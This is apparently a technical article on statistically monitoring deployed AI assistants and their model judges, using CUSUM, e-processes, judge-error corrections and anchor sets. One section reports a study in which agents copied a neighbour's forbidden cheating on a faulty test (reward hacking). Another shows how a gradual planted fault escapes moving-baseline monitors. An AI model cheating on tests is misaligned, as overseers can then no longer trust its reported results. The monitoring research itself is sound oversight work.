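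The first four versions of the WATCH paper contained an error in the main theorem. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the next observation may depend on which observations came before but not on their order. The null hypothesis above meets this condition, so the experiments remain valid. Conversations in which users rephrase a question right after a refusal would violate the condition.

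### When refusals come in clusters

Positive correlation shortens the ARL because CUSUM raises a false alarm when many refusals fall close together, and correlated refusals cluster more often. If every pair among m conversations has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For example, if a team scores every message and each user sends six, with a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.5 times as large. By a normal approximation, this cuts the ARL of the plain CUSUM from about 140 years to four or five.

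Much weaker correlations matter if they hold across a whole day's traffic. If a flu wave or a news story gives any two of the day's 1,000 scored conversations a correlation of 0.001, the variance of the daily count doubles and the ARL falls to about ten months. A correlation this small is very hard to detect in pairs of conversations, but it affects the daily counts as if the true refusal rate varied by about 0.4 percentage points from day to day.

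Daily and weekly cycles are easier to handle because they are predictable. Suppose the refusal rate is 1.6% on weekdays and 3% at weekends, for an average of 2%. CUSUM then rises by about 4.4 every weekend, so noise has to add only about 7 more to reach 11.5 and cause a false alarm. If the team includes the day of the week in p, this rise disappears.

When clusters come from single users, it is usually enough to aggregate each user's conversations into one verdict a day, such as whether the assistant refused any of their legitimate requests. For causes that affect everyone, the team can monitor daily totals, but it needs to measure how much these totals vary in quiet periods rather than assume that conversations are independent. If the variance is doubled, the threshold has to rise from 11.5 to about 23, which increases the delay in detecting a rise to 3% from 5.2 days to about 10.4.

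Block resampling lets the team estimate the ARL without a formula for the dependence. The team draws whole weeks at random from a quiet period, with replacement, joins them into long artificial streams and records how long the detector runs before a false alarm. Using whole weeks preserves the weekly cycle and clusters that last a few days, but breaks any dependence between one week and the next. Half a year of data provides only 26 blocks, and the artificial streams will contain no flu wave if the original data has none.

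#### Agents that copy each other

In teams of AI agents, one bad action can cause the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 12 networks of 256 agents that worked on programming problems with a faulty test. An agent could pass this test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but nobody cheated on the second problem.

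Neighbours in a network also work on the same problem, which could explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%. But in separate experiments, Vaid varied what agents saw and found that 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect depends on the model. The networks used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

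A monitor that treats 256 such agents as 256 independent observations greatly overstates its evidence. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, the 256 agents provide about as much evidence as ten independent observations. The team can count each network as one observation, but it then needs many networks. It also has to decide whether an outbreak counts as a change, since the models' weights stayed the same.

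Including the neighbours' behaviour in the risk adjustment would be a mistake here, because their cheating is part of the fault. If a team set p to 0.44 for agents with a cheating neighbour and 0.02 for the others, it would expect more cheating as the outbreak spread, and the risk-adjusted CUSUM would keep drifting down.

### Baselines that learn the fault

One way to handle a baseline that goes out of date is to recalculate it continually from recent data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and recalculated control limits in a simulation of five agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. Limits set from a fixed early period repeatedly raised alarms about this normal learning. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps adjusted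 to it and raised few alarms.

The researchers then made one agent start giving a planted phrase instead of real answers. When the rate of planted answers rose to 75% within 10 steps, the moving limits detected the fault. When the rise took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the fault and mostly failed to detect it, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low.

Helm and colleagues also prove that once a sudden, lasting shift has filled the window, the chance of an alarm is the same as if nothing had happened. CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline comes from a moving window. In the running example, suppose the team uses the average of the previous 14 days as its baseline and the refusal rate jumps from 2% to 3%. The CUSUM for averages would on average rise to about 20 within a week and then decline, so it might never reach its alarm threshold of 28. A slow increase of 0.01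 percentage points a day would stay less than 0.1 points above the moving baseline and could continue undetected for years.

Steiner and colleagues warned in 2000 that continual updating can hide small, gradual changes in a surgeon's performance. Helm and colleagues go further and conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every adversary, though they have proved this only for moving baselines. They suggest running different detectors side by side, because one may catch a fault too slow for another to detect.

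For ordinary traffic shifts, the team can avoid much of this problem by letting the baseline follow the prompts but not the scores. A risk-adjusted CUSUM with fixed values of p does this, and so does WATCH, which keeps its calibration set fixed once it starts reweighting. This approach doesn't help with an assistant that has a memory or searches a changing collection of documents, because its replies to the same prompt may change for good reasons. The values of p then need occasional updates, and before each update people should read a sample of the refusals from the period that supplies the new values. The team should also keep the original values and compare each update with them. Ten updates that each raise p for medical questions by half a percentage point would take it from 11% to 16%, even if no single update looked suspicious.

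## Correcting for errors and changes in the model judge

The corrections for traffic assume that a reply the judge marks as a refusal really is one. No judge is that accurate. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of truly bad outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of good outputs that it flags wrongly. If a share p of all outputs is bad, the judge flags

f + (s − f)p

of them. This is the sum of the bad outputs it catches, sp, and its false flags, f(1 − p).

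The table applies the formula to the 900 general conversations in each day's sample. The assistant refuses 1% of these conversations, and the judge starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What happens | True refusal rate | Flagged share | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1.89% | 17 |
| Assistant refuses twice as often | 2% | 2.78% | 25 |
| Judge's false-positive rate rises to 2% | 1% | 2.88% | 26 |

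Even on an ordinary day, more than half of the 17 flags are mistakes. A worse assistant and a worse judge lead to daily flag counts that differ by only one.

### A judge that errs at a steady rate

Steady errors don't cause false alarms as long as the team measures the baseline with the same judge, but they slow detection, as the CUSUM example with 1% false flags showed. If the judge also misses a tenth of refusals, a rise in the overall refusal rate from 2% to 3% raises the flagged share from 2.78% to 3.67%, and the first-order delay grows from 7.5 days in that example to 8.6 days.

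Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge helps little, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this tendency on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the same errors every time). Judges from the Qwen3 family scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, so extra votes barely changed their accuracy.

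The team needs to correct the errors when it wants the true rate, for example to report how many users met a refusal. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. In the first row of the table, it gives (1.89% − 1%)/0.89 = 1%, which is the true value. The correction doesn't speed up detection, because it increases the noise by the same factor as the signal.

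#### How many human labels it takes

The team has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have labelled, and any error in the estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, allow for this in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α:

1. People label a small sample of outputs, of which m₁ turn out to be bad and m₀ good. The judge scores the same outputs, which gives estimates of s and f.
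2. The formula converts the limit into a flagged share, α′ = f + (s − f)α.
3. The judge scores n further outputs. The model passes if the flagged share is below

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ].

The terms under the root are the variances from judging only n outputs, from estimating s and from estimating f. With the factor 1.645, a model that should fail has about a 5% chance of passing.

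Suppose the team wants to show that the overall refusal rate is below 3%, and the true rate is 2%. People label 1,000 conversations, 20 of them refusals, and the judge scores another 30,000. If the refusal rate were 3%, the judge would be expected to flag 3.67% of conversations. To allow for uncertainty, the assistant passes only if the judge flags less than 3.04%. At the true rate, the judge is expected to flag 2.78%, so the assistant passes about 75% of the time. With the human labels alone, it would pass about 60% of the time.

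If the team knew s and f exactly, the assistant would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues use the term Oracle Gap for the difference between that pass rate and the pass rate when s and f are estimated. Judging more conversations would hardly narrow the gap here, because more than 90% of the variance comes from the small human-labelled sample.

A poor judge can be worse than none. For large samples, the corrected test beats human labels alone only if

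(s − f)² > [ α²s(1 − s)/p + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

In the example, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.69, so the judge helps a little. If the judge's false-positive rate were 2%, the sides would be 0.77 and 1.17, and the team would do better to ignore the judge and count the refusals that people found.

Real judges often fail to meet this condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none gave more precise estimates than the human labels alone. The result depends on the task, since GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

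Which conversations the team labels also matters. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad outputs, which suggests that about 80 of the 1,000 labelled conversations should be refusals. A random sample contains only 20. The team can't find the extra refusals by searching only the conversations the judge flags, because that would leave out the refusals the judge misses, and the team would then overestimate s.

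Feng and colleagues designed their test for a single look at the data, and its normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare. The test suits a check before a release better than continuous monitoring.

#### Error rates that depend on the reply

A judge's average error rate can change with the traffic even if the judge stays the same, because its error rate can differ between kinds of reply. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of good general replies and 5.5% of good medical ones, for an average of about 1%. If the medical share of the traffic doubles, the average rises to about 1.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified version of its correction method for such cases.

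Updates to the assistant can cause the same problem, because the new version writes different replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same estimates of s and f, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

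The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at separating right from wrong answers for Gemma 3, where s − f was 0.09, than for Qwen 2.5, where it was 0.38. The correction divides by s − f, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. This was an extreme case, and the distortion was much smaller on mathematics questions. A team that updates its assistant should still have people label some of the new version's replies before it relies on the old s and f.

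### Prediction-powered monitoring

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge without estimating s and f. The judge scores many outputs, people label a few of them, and the labels correct the judge's average. For a chosen weight η, the estimate is the sum of two parts:

- η times the judge's average score on the unlabelled outputs
- the average of (true score − η × judge's score) on the labelled outputs.

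The judge's errors enter the two parts of the estimate with opposite signs and cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, though a more accurate judge makes it less noisy. With η = 0, the estimate does not use the judge.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which checks whether the average error since launch exceeds the baseline error by more than a tolerance. The original test uses only labelled outputs. In the experiments with the new version, each step provided one labelled output and 15 unlabelled ones.

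The monitor chooses η using only earlier steps, and gives the judge more weight when its scores have followed the true scores more closely. The alarm rule and the limit on false alarms are the same as in the original test, and the limit holds without any assumption about the judge's quality.

In the running example, suppose people label 63 of the day's 1,000 sampled conversations, about one in 16. The table gives the typical error of the daily estimate when the true refusal rate is 2%.

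| Basis of the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 63 human labels alone | 1.8 percentage points |
| 63 labels and the judge, with the best η (0.6) | 1.2 percentage points |
| Judge alone, with s and f known exactly | 0.6 percentage points |

With the judge, 63 labels are as informative as about 135 without it. Relying on known error rates for the judge would halve the typical error again, but only while those rates stay the same. The prediction-powered estimate remains unbiased even if the provider replaces the judge overnight, as long as the same version scores both the labelled and unlabelled outputs of each step.

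This protection requires fresh labels. Lee and colleagues show that a prediction-powered estimate with an old calibration set becomes biased when the true rate changes. Using labels from a time when the refusal rate was 2%, the team would subtract 0.78 percentage points from the flagged share. If the refusal rate then rose to 10%, the judge would flag 9.9%, and the team would report 9.1%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 10% if the judge's error rates had not changed.

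In Zhang and colleagues' test on a language model, using the judge brought the alarm only slightly earlier. They monitored the answers of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, to benchmark questions, and from step 200 they added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500 with the judge, compared with step 530 with the labels alone. A better judge led to an earlier alarm. With the adaptive η, the alarm came on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

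The gain is small partly because a single step's estimate can now lie between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1. The confidence limits have to allow for this wider range, so a judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the noise enough to compensate.

### What happens when the judge changes

A team that can't afford fresh human labels every day needs another way to detect when the judge model has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows how much a new version can differ from the old one. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, so any systematic difference in the scores came from the judge.

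| Replacement | Effect on the scores | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Rose by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Fell for weak proposals, rose for strong ones | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% landed on a single value | Don't use the new judge |

The new Mistral version still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading its comments might not have noticed that its scores had become useless. A team also can't assume that a newer judge is more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four datasets and found no reliable gain from one to the next.

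The Gemma replacement shows why comparing averages isn't enough. The new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. The judge would therefore look stricter on a test set of weak proposals, more lenient on a set of strong ones, and unchanged on average with the right mixture of the two.

When a team plans to replace its judge, Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls on items of known and varied quality. The team first checks whether the new scores cluster on one value or no longer separate good items from bad ones. It then checks whether the two judges rank the items differently, by more than the ranking varies when the same version scores them twice. The team can rely on a comparison of average scores only if both checks are satisfactory. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, but then applied the fixed rule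 to two further pairs of models. The rule correctly indicated, for example, that GPT-5.5 scored more strictly than GPT-5.4 and needed recalibration.

Providers don't always announce when they replace a model. The repeated letter "x" and the border inputs that reveal a changed assistant would also work on a judge. They would show the team that the judge had changed, but not whether its scores had changed or by how much.

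### Anchors that only the judge can move

Li designed a monitor to determine, after an alarm, whether the product or the judge has changed. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every reply from the product, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them. The main monitor combines their scores as in prediction-powered inference, with the strong judge's scores in place of human labels, and uses a betting test to detect a fall in quality.

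The monitor runs a separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion, because a fall in one topic's scores can disappear in the overall average. In Li's tests, a version that pooled the topics never detected a mild fall in one of them. With six topics and five criteria, there are 30 e-processes, and the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth of any one reaches 300. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

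The main monitor treats the strong judge's scores as correct, so if that judge becomes stricter, the product appears to get worse. Li therefore adds an anchor set of 200 replies with human ratings. Before monitoring starts, the team calculates the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Then, after every fifth live reply, the current strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again, and a second group of e-processes tests whether the gap has risen or fallen. Because the anchors and their ratings stay the same, a shift in the average gap would come from the judge rather than the product.

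A change in the judge may trigger the main monitor before it shows up in the anchor scores, so the team has to wait before deciding what caused the alarm. The guard window, W, is the length of this wait, counted in live replies.

| Main monitor | Anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change |
| Quiet | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or up to W replies later | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm up to W replies later | Product |

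If the product and the judge both change, the verdict is still "judge", because the team can't trust the main monitor until they recalibrate the judge. When only the product changes, the chance of ever reaching a "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the guard window is. A longer window does delay the verdict on a product fault.

#### A new version and a stricter prompt

Li tested the method on two collections of 1,498 items with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains assistant replies, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after item 300. Li ran 60 streams for each condition.

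In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced the strong judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new judge's average scores were higher by 0.02 to 0.07 on almost every criterion. The anchors detected the replacement in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and in 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams, after a median of about 500 and 550 items respectively. The method never attributed the change to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main monitor tests only for falling quality and a more lenient judge can't make quality appear to fall.

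In a harder test, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Most average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, so the new prompt could set off the main monitor as if the product had got worse. Li ran 120 streams per dataset, and in half of them the product got worse as well. The table shows how many of the 120 ended with the wrong verdict, "product".

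| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The larger shift on TL;DR was easier to attribute because it showed up in the anchors sooner. Extending the window from 50 to 300 items did not reduce the number of real product faults the method identified.

#### Too few anchors

The method fails if the main monitor detects a change much sooner than the anchors do. Li simulated a judge whose scores suddenly dropped by 0.25. With 200 anchors, one re-scored after every fifth reply, the median detection delay was 120 items on HelpSteer2, and all 60 verdicts were correct. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every twentieth reply, the delay grew to 420 items. The main monitor had usually raised its alarm about 300 items earlier, so the 50-item guard window had already closed. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the product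 in 48 of the 60 streams, and in 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

Improving the main monitor can therefore make the verdicts worse. When Li increased the share of replies that the strong judge scored but left the anchors unchanged, the main monitor reacted sooner to the stricter prompt, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product more often. A team that speeds up the main monitor also has to collect more anchor scores or accept a longer guard window.

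The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every reply. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this, the strong judge's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. Even at that cost, it identified only 41 of 60 real product faults on HelpSteer2, though it identified 56 of 60 on TL;DR. A cheaper version, at 21%, re-scores anchors less often and uses the strong judge sparingly until evidence of a change builds up, but it misses most product faults.

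#### Three detectors on the same anchor scores

Li also ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. One was an ordinary z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every score. The other was a Page–Hinkley test. Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without a change, so that it would raise a false alarm on about 10% of such streams. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first, then the TL;DR result.

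| Detector | False alarms without a change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test is too unreliable to use here. In streams with a change, it raised its alarm too early in 16 of 60 cases on HelpSteer2. The e-process's 97% for the new version means 58 of 60 streams, although Li reports 60 of 60 elsewhere. In the other two streams, the e-process probably raised its alarm before the change.

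Page–Hinkley kept to its false-alarm limit but missed most of the small shifts. The test works best for shifts near the size it is designed for, and with a smaller allowance it might have detected the new version more often. The result therefore doesn't show that e-processes are generally better at detecting small changes. The e-process does have practical advantages, because it adapts its bets to the size of the shift and needs no separate streams to set its threshold.

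#### Applying the method to refusals

These results come from a single study with short streams. In the running example, 1,200 scored conversations arrive in just over a day, but a judge might stay the same for months. Li's betting test sets its stakes from the average of all past anchor scores, so it would take longer to detect a change after a long quiet period. For long-term monitoring, the team could run an e-detector on the anchor scores instead.

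Li's simulations also used stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A real judge's scores vary from one call to the next. A team should score each anchor several times before monitoring begins, because an error in the baseline gap would make some bets profitable even if the judge never changed.

Yes-or-no verdicts need more anchors than graded scores do. The old and new judges in Li's first test gave different scores to between 17% and 37% of the HelpSteer2 items, depending on the criterion, so 200 anchors contained plenty of evidence. Suppose instead that the refusal judge's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, and the team has 200 good replies as anchors. On average, the judge flags only two more of them than before, and about 13% of the time it flags no additional ones. If the judge gives the same verdict each time, scoring these anchors more often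 can't reveal the change. The team could use several thousand anchors, or choose borderline replies whose verdicts are more likely to flip. Borderline replies would reveal a change sooner but would exaggerate its effect on ordinary traffic.

The method is also weak when the judge changes on only one topic, because Li's anchors pool all topics. If the judge became stricter only about medical replies, and these made up 10% of the anchors, the average gap would move a tenth as much as if the judge had become stricter about everything. The main monitor, which watches each topic separately, would probably raise its alarm first, and the method would attribute the change to the product. Extra medical anchors with their own e-process would help, but they would require more calls to the judge.

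Anchor labels can also become outdated. If the team decides that the assistant should no longer answer certain questions about drug doses, some of the refusals that people once labelled unjustified become correct. A judge that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels, and the method will detect a change in the judge. Whenever the standard changes, people need to relabel the anchors, and the team then has to recalculate the baseline gap.

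## Setting the false-alarm rate

To choose a threshold, a team first decides how many false alarms it can accept. Suppose that in the running example two people spend a day on each alarm, reading conversations and checking recent updates, and the team can accept one false alarm in 100 days. That means an ARL of 100,000 judged conversations.

The threshold of 11.5 used so far guarantees this ARL but is far too strict. It gives a true ARL of about 140 years and slows detection.

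### A threshold that matches the target

A short calculation gives a better threshold. Let W be the CUSUM sum, and follow the quantity e^W − W − 1, which is zero when W is zero. Before a change, each conversation leaves e^W the same on average, because the likelihood ratio averages 1, and lowers W by an average of D₀ = 0.00194. The quantity therefore grows by about D₀ per conversation. Resets barely affect it, because its curve is flat at zero. When the alarm goes off, W is about h, so

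ARL ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D₀.

An ARL of 100,000 requires h ≈ 5.3. The same argument, applied to W + e^−W − 1 after the change, gives the average delay:

delay ≈ (h + e^−h − 1) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 0.0022. At h = 5.3 the delay is about 1,900 conversations, or 1.9 days. At 11.5 it is 4.7 days, slightly less than the 5.2 days from the first-order formula, which ignores the help that resets give. On the daily counts from the first three weeks, the lower threshold would have brought the alarm forward from Sunday to Friday without causing a false alarm.

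Judging more conversations a day also shortens the delay, even though the threshold h must rise to keep the same number of days between false alarms. With 2,000 a day, the target becomes 200,000 conversations between false alarms, h rises to about 6.0 and the delay falls to 1.1 days.

Both formulas leave out overshoot. The error is small here because a refusal adds only 0.405. Allowing for overshoot would increase the calculated ARL by roughly 15% and the calculated delay by an hour or two.

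The ARL formula can be badly wrong when the steps are larger. In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) simulated a CUSUM for measurements whose average quadruples after the change, so that one observation can move the sum a long way. At their highest threshold, the simulated ARL was 397 observations, while the formula above gives 57. Their own approximation, which includes overshoot, gives 407, but at their lowest threshold it gives 11.9 compared with 8.0 in the simulation. A team whose scores can jump like this should rely on simulation.

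### The chance of a false alarm in a given period

An ARL of 100 days does not promise 100 quiet days. For CUSUM, the chance of at least one false alarm within m observations is approximately

1 − exp(−m/ARL).

With an ARL of 100 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% within a day, 26% within 30 days, 63% within 100 days and 97% within a year. Half of all first false alarms come within 69 days.

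The approximation works because CUSUM keeps restarting. Each attempt to reach the threshold has the same small chance of success, so a long quiet period doesn't change the chance of a false alarm in the next week. Pollak and Tartakovsky prove the result for CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure when the threshold is high and the scores are independent, with a continuous distribution that doesn't change. In their simulations, with 100,000 runs per threshold, the fit for CUSUM was already very good at an ARL of about 120 observations. Yes-or-no verdicts are not continuous, but the restart argument applies to them too. Correlated verdicts are a bigger problem, because they bunch false alarms in bad weeks.

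A team may care more about false alarms in a particular period than about the average. The table shows the detection delay under three requirements in the running example. The last row uses a detector described below, and its delay is for a change 100 days after launch.

| Requirement | ARL needed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 100 days on average | 100 days | 1.9 days |
| At most a 5% chance of one within a year | 19.5 years | 3.9 days |
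| At most a 5% chance of one ever | Infinite | About 6 days |

Compared with the first requirement, the second raises h from 5.3 to 9.5 but adds only two days to the delay.

### When a long average hides early alarms

The exponential formula applies to CUSUM and closely related detectors. Other detectors can raise most of their false alarms much earlier than the ARL, as the rule with an ARL of 4 did half the time. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs an extreme case that can be illustrated with coins.

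Each observation is an infinite row of coin tosses. Before the change, one unknown coin always lands heads and the others are fair. After the change, all the coins are fair. At the start, the detector picks one coin at random, with some coins more likely to be picked than others. It raises an alarm when that coin first lands tails or at a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the desired ARL divided by the probability of picking that coin.

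Suppose the desired ARL is 100,000 and the detector has a 1% chance of picking the odd coin. In 99% of runs it picks a fair coin and raises a false alarm after two observations on average. In the other 1% it waits for the deadline, 10 million observations away, and these runs alone bring the average to 100,000. After a real change, the average delay is at most two observations. The detector raises a false alarm at the first observation in almost half of all runs, even though its ARL and delay are both very good.

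Besides an ARL of at least γ, Ramdas therefore requires that the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations be at most n/γ, which e-detectors already satisfy. Neither requirement is enough alone. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at a random moment among the first γ observations satisfies the second, but its ARL is only about γ/2. CUSUM on independent scores approximately satisfies both, because 1 − exp(−n/ARL) is never more than n/ARL. A team that tunes another detector by simulation should check how many runs end early as well as the average run length.

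### Spending a fixed error budget

Any detector with a finite ARL eventually raises a false alarm. To limit the chance of *ever* raising one, Saha and Ramdas change the starting wealth of the gamblers in an e-detector. The gambler who starts at observation s receives πₛ instead of 1, and these weights add up to at most 1. The total wealth is then an e-process, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

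The weights must shrink over time, so a late gambler starts poor and needs longer to reach the threshold. Saha and Ramdas suggest

πₛ = c / (s × (1 + ln s)²),

where c is about 0.59. After 100 days, or 100,000 conversations, a new gambler receives about one 26-millionth of the original budget. With α = 5%, that gambler must multiply this wealth by about 530 million, while a threshold of 100,000 in an ordinary e-detector requires a factor of only 100,000. The extra factor of 5,300 takes about 3.9 days to earn after a rise in refusals to 3%. For a change after three years, the delay grows by a further 1.2 days.

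The detection delay depends on how fast the weights shrink. The simpler choice 1/(s(s + 1)) also adds up to 1, but it would leave the gambler at day 100 with about one ten-billionth of the budget and add another 2.7 days of delay. Some extra delay is unavoidable. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector with this guarantee is equally quick to detect changes at any time up to T, it must have an extra delay that grows roughly with the logarithm of T.

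For most teams this trade-off isn't worthwhile, because they can tolerate a false alarm every few years. It makes more sense when an alarm triggers a drastic step, such as taking the assistant offline. If the assistant has a planned end date, equal weights give a shorter delay. Over a year of 365,000 judged conversations, an ordinary e-detector with a threshold of 7.3 million keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, with a delay of about four days.

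### Guarantee, formula, simulation or replay

A guarantee requires calculating only a logarithm, and it holds even when the team knows little about the distribution. How far the guaranteed ARL falls below the actual ARL depends on the detector. The gap is very small for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Pollak and Tartakovsky found that its ARL is the threshold times a constant for overshoot, and their simulations matched this almost exactly even at an ARL of 4. For CUSUM, the actual ARL in the running example is about 500 times the guaranteed one.

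The two detectors therefore need very different thresholds for the same ARL, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) stresses. CUSUM's threshold of 5.3 corresponds to about 200 (e^5.3) on the likelihood-ratio scale, while Shiryaev–Roberts needs a threshold of nearly 100,000. A team that switched to Shiryaev–Roberts but kept the threshold at 200 would get several false alarms a day.

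A formula such as the one for h = 5.3 is quick and shows how the ARL depends on the threshold, but it assumes independent scores and small steps. Simulation doesn't require small steps. The team generates verdicts with a 2% refusal rate, runs the detector until it raises an alarm, and repeats. Since the standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, 1,000 runs give the ARL to within about 3%. This takes 100 million simulated verdicts, which an ordinary computer can handle.

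In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored language models that choose among fixed options. They ran a CUSUM and two other tests on the models' decisions, and used simulation to set thresholds at which at most 5% of streams without a shift raised an alarm. This limit applies only to streams of the simulated length. By the exponential formula, a monitor that runs ten times as long has about a 40% chance of a false alarm.

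Simulated verdicts are only as realistic as the team's assumptions about its traffic. Replaying past traffic through the detector tests it on flu waves, weekends and other patterns the team may have forgotten to simulate. But at the target rate, a year of logs contains only three or four false alarms, which is too few to estimate the ARL precisely. A count of four is compatible with any ARL from about 36 to 335 days. The logs may also contain real changes that nobody noticed.

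Replaying the same logs at a lower threshold gives the team more false alarms to compare with the formula's prediction. At h = 3.2, the formula predicts a false alarm about every ten days, or 35 in a year. If the replay produces 70, the scores vary more than the formula assumes, and the threshold of 5.3 is also too low. A sensible order is to start from the formula, check it by simulation, and then use replay to find out whether real traffic produces more false alarms than predicted.

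### Fifty monitors at once

Most teams monitor more than refusals. Suppose the judge checks every sampled conversation for 50 kinds of fault, each with a baseline of 2%, and the team wants to detect a rise to 3% in any of them. If each monitor has an ARL of 100 days, the team will get a false alarm about every two days. Separate monitors for general and medical questions avoided this problem because each conversation entered only one of them, whereas here each conversation enters all 50.

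To keep the overall rate at one false alarm in 100 days with 50 monitors, each monitor needs an ARL of 5,000 days, or 5 million conversations. Compared with a single monitor, this raises the threshold from 5.3 to about 9.2 and the delay from 1.9 to about 3.7 days. The delay less than doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the ARL.

Dividing the budget equally is the Bonferroni method. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that it works for e-detectors. With K monitors and a threshold of K/β for each, the expected number of false reports is at most β times the expected number of observations, whenever the team stops to look. The monitors needn't be independent, which matters when they all score the same conversations. But each bet must be fair given all the monitors' past data, not just its own monitor's past scores.

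#### Controlling the share of false reports

A team running many monitors might accept a few false reports if most are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported changes that are false. No detector with a finite ARL can keep this rate below 100% in the worst case. If nothing ever changes, a team that waits for its first alarm will have only false reports, however long it waited.

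Dandapanthula and Ramdas avoid this problem by dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, a measure they call error over patience. A team that will report within 30,000 conversations and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% sets α = 0.1/30,000. It then finds the largest number r for which at least r monitors have reached K/(αr), and reports those r monitors.

In the example, a behaviour that changes alone must reach 15 million, but if five change together, each needs to reach only 3 million. This shortens the delay by about 0.7 days when an update damages several behaviours at once. The disadvantage is that real changes also lower the threshold for false reports. If four behaviours have really changed, the guaranteed average wait for the first false report falls to a fifth of its usual length, whereas under Bonferroni it stays the same.

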